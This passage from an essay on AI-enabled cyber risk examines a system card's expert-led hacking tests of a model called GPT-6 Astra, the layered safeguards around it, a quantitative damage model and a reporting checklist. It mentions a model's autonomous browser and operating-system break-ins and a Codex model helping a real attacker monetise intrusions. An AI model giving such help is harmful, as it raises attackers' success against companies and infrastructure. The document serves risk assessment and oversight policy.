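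Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the released product, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In the other test, Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours. The model needed no technical guidance in either test, but a beginner might not have noticed that the first browser attack was aimed at an easier target.

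OpenAI still had to judge whether Astra could attack "many" hardened systems, because the two expert-led tests covered only two. In Irregular's tests, Astra also found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it did not succeed against a fully hardened target. The rating therefore depends on Astra's peak ability, the low effort needed to elicit it, and a judgement about how far a few successes generalise.

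In its threat model, OpenAI considered whether Astra reduces the "expertise, time, cost, or operational effort" needed for three kinds of catastrophe: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions. The public card gives no figures for any of these reductions.

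Anthropic had restricted access to its model, whereas OpenAI mostly limited what the public could do with Astra. OpenAI combined trained refusals with classifiers run on the model's internal activity, monitors that can block an answer, and account bans. Accounts that look risky get stricter refusals, and verified defenders can apply for looser ones through the Daybreak programme. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a demonstration exploit from accounts without Daybreak access and 92% from accounts with it. The expert-led tests therefore don't measure how much effort an ordinary user of the product would need.

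### From a test score to expected damage

Capability thresholds can trigger safeguards without anyone estimating the harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that a company then can't know how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are enough. The team, led by the non-profit SaferAI, built nine models of different kinds of attack. Each combines four quantities:

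expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, they divide an attack into steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and estimate a probability for each. Suppose an attack has four steps, with chances of 80%, 50%, 50% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier steps worked. The whole attack then succeeds 10% of the time. If a model raises one of the 50% steps to 80%, the total becomes 16%. But if the model can't help with a step that has a 1% chance, the attack can't succeed more than 1% of the time, however easy the other steps become.

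Lower elicitation effort can change all four quantities. More people may try, and each may try more often. A model that completes a step alone raises the chance of success for someone who couldn't have done that step. Average damage could rise or fall, since newcomers may choose smaller victims while skilled attackers take on larger ones. In an invented example, a new model attracts 200 newcomers to a crime that 100 experienced people already commit.

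| | Before | Experienced people, after | Newcomers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Attempts each per year | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 16% | 4% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected yearly damage | $20 million | $48 million | $2 million |

The number of attackers triples to 300, but nearly all of the extra damage comes from experienced people who now work faster. An analyst who treated all 300 as experienced would predict $144 million in damage instead of $50 million. If there were 2,000 newcomers, they would cause $20 million in damage, so the answer still depends on the number of newcomers.

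Murray and colleagues use threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate what each value would be without AI. They then ask how each value would change for a model with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench. Finally, they draw many random combinations from the estimated ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation), which gives a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure.

The weakest part is the link between a benchmark score and the number of criminals, which relies on expert judgement. For one of the nine attack types, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their estimates diverged more as the benchmark tasks got harder. To widen coverage, the team used language models to simulate the experts, and one human expert checked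 the results for implausible values. The simulated experts were more certain than the real ones and often predicted less uplift, but they had no new data, so their certainty is not a reason to trust them more.

The 2025 models raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine attack types. Low-skilled attackers did not consistently gain more than skilled ones, and none of the four quantities dominated. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but the method is still useful for locating a disagreement. If two people agree on the solve rate but their estimates of the number of attackers differ tenfold, they know that more tests of the model won't resolve their disagreement.

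Effort measurements could replace some of the guesses. Solve rates at several levels of help would support separate estimates for newcomers and experienced attackers, whereas a benchmark score at one level doesn't show who could obtain it. They would also give the method a scale that takes longer to saturate than Cybench did. Estimating how many people are willing to attack would still require judgement.

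Each safeguard is meant to lower a different term in the same formula. Restricting access reduces the number of attackers who can use the model, and banning accounts reduces how many attempts they make. Blocking requests for exploits lowers the chance of success at one step, unless the attacker can get an exploit elsewhere.

### Whether to act on effort alone

The effort needed to elicit a model's abilities can fall before its peak ability rises, as when further training made GPT-3 much easier to use with little change in its academic scores. A developer that waits for a higher best-elicited score would miss such a change and lose time to set up access controls and monitoring, which work best if they are in place before criminals start using the model.

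There is an argument for waiting, at least for models that stay on a company's servers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggests that small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed first, and the company can then withdraw the model. But a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Even with hosted models, the attacker whose logs OALABS studied got into at least 14 companies. Early misuse is a less reliable warning because companies don't always detect it in time.

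A better objection is that low elicitation effort helps defenders too. A small charity with no security staff could ask a model to check its website, and maintainers of free software could find flaws before criminals do. Withholding a model from everyone would lose these benefits. Google cites the potential for automated defence as one reason not to recommend stricter protection against theft for models at its cyber threshold.

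Attackers benefit sooner than defenders, though, because they can use a flaw as soon as the exploit works, while defenders have to write a repair, test it and get it installed on every affected machine. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start by letting selected organisations use the model first. This only partly answers the objection, since the charity was unlikely to be among them.

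Lack of skill is also only one of the limits on crime. Most people who could rob a neighbour don't want to. Those who want to steal through a computer must turn access or data into money, which may mean finding a buyer they can trust or collecting a ransom without revealing who they are. They also risk prison. The OALABS attacker needed help making money and was careless about hiding his identity. If limits other than skill hold back most potential criminals, a large fall in elicitation effort may produce few new successful criminals.

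These limits are weaker for some attackers than for others. The hacktivist who published people's personal data didn't need to sell it, and a government that shelters its hackers removes much of their fear of arrest. Models can also help with the business side, as Codex did for the OALABS attacker. Fear of arrest restrains only people who expect to be caught. A careless beginner may overestimate how well he is hidden, and catching him afterwards doesn't undo the damage.

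Lower effort alone therefore seems a good reason to monitor use more closely and to check who gets the riskiest functions, since most defenders would keep their access. Withholding a whole model hurts defenders much more, so it should require evidence that the easier attacks would also do serious harm.

### What a report must state

A developer can make that case only if outsiders can check its claim about effort. The table lists what outsiders need to do so and compares the two expert-led tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card against that list.

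| What to report | Why it matters | GPT-6 Astra, expert-led tests |
|---|---|---|
| Exact help given | Fixes the help level | Partly: a goal, source code and research tools, with no expert ideas allowed; one follow-up request in the browser test; prompts not published |
| Who wrote the prompts | Experts may put knowledge into simple wording | Not given |
| Tools and scaffold | Tools can do part of the user's work | Mostly: Codex at its "Ultra" reasoning setting, web access, up to 64 subagents, debuggers and similar tools; version of Codex not given |
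| Attempts | One success may follow many failures | Not given |
| Cost | Money can replace skill | Hours only; no price or token count |
| Safeguard status | Separates the test from the product | Not given |
| Older model, same conditions | Shows whether anything changed | Not given |
| Uncertainty | Shows how far chance could explain the result | No interval or success rate |

OpenAI reports other tests in the same card more fully. On Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges based on software like that in its internal systems, Astra solved 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, and OpenAI reports results for one attempt and for four. With four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%, and Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens. These comparisons include the older model, but only with the same help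 as Astra.

OpenAI also warns that its evaluations are a lower bound on ability, because more prompting or a different scaffold might bring out more. That caution applies to the best-elicited score. Without the number of attempts, elicitation effort could be understated and the model could look easier to use than it is, because a user would also have to spend effort on any failed runs.

OpenAI could fill in most of the table's missing entries from its own records. Only the comparison with Sol would need new work, and it should include runs in which experts can help the older model.
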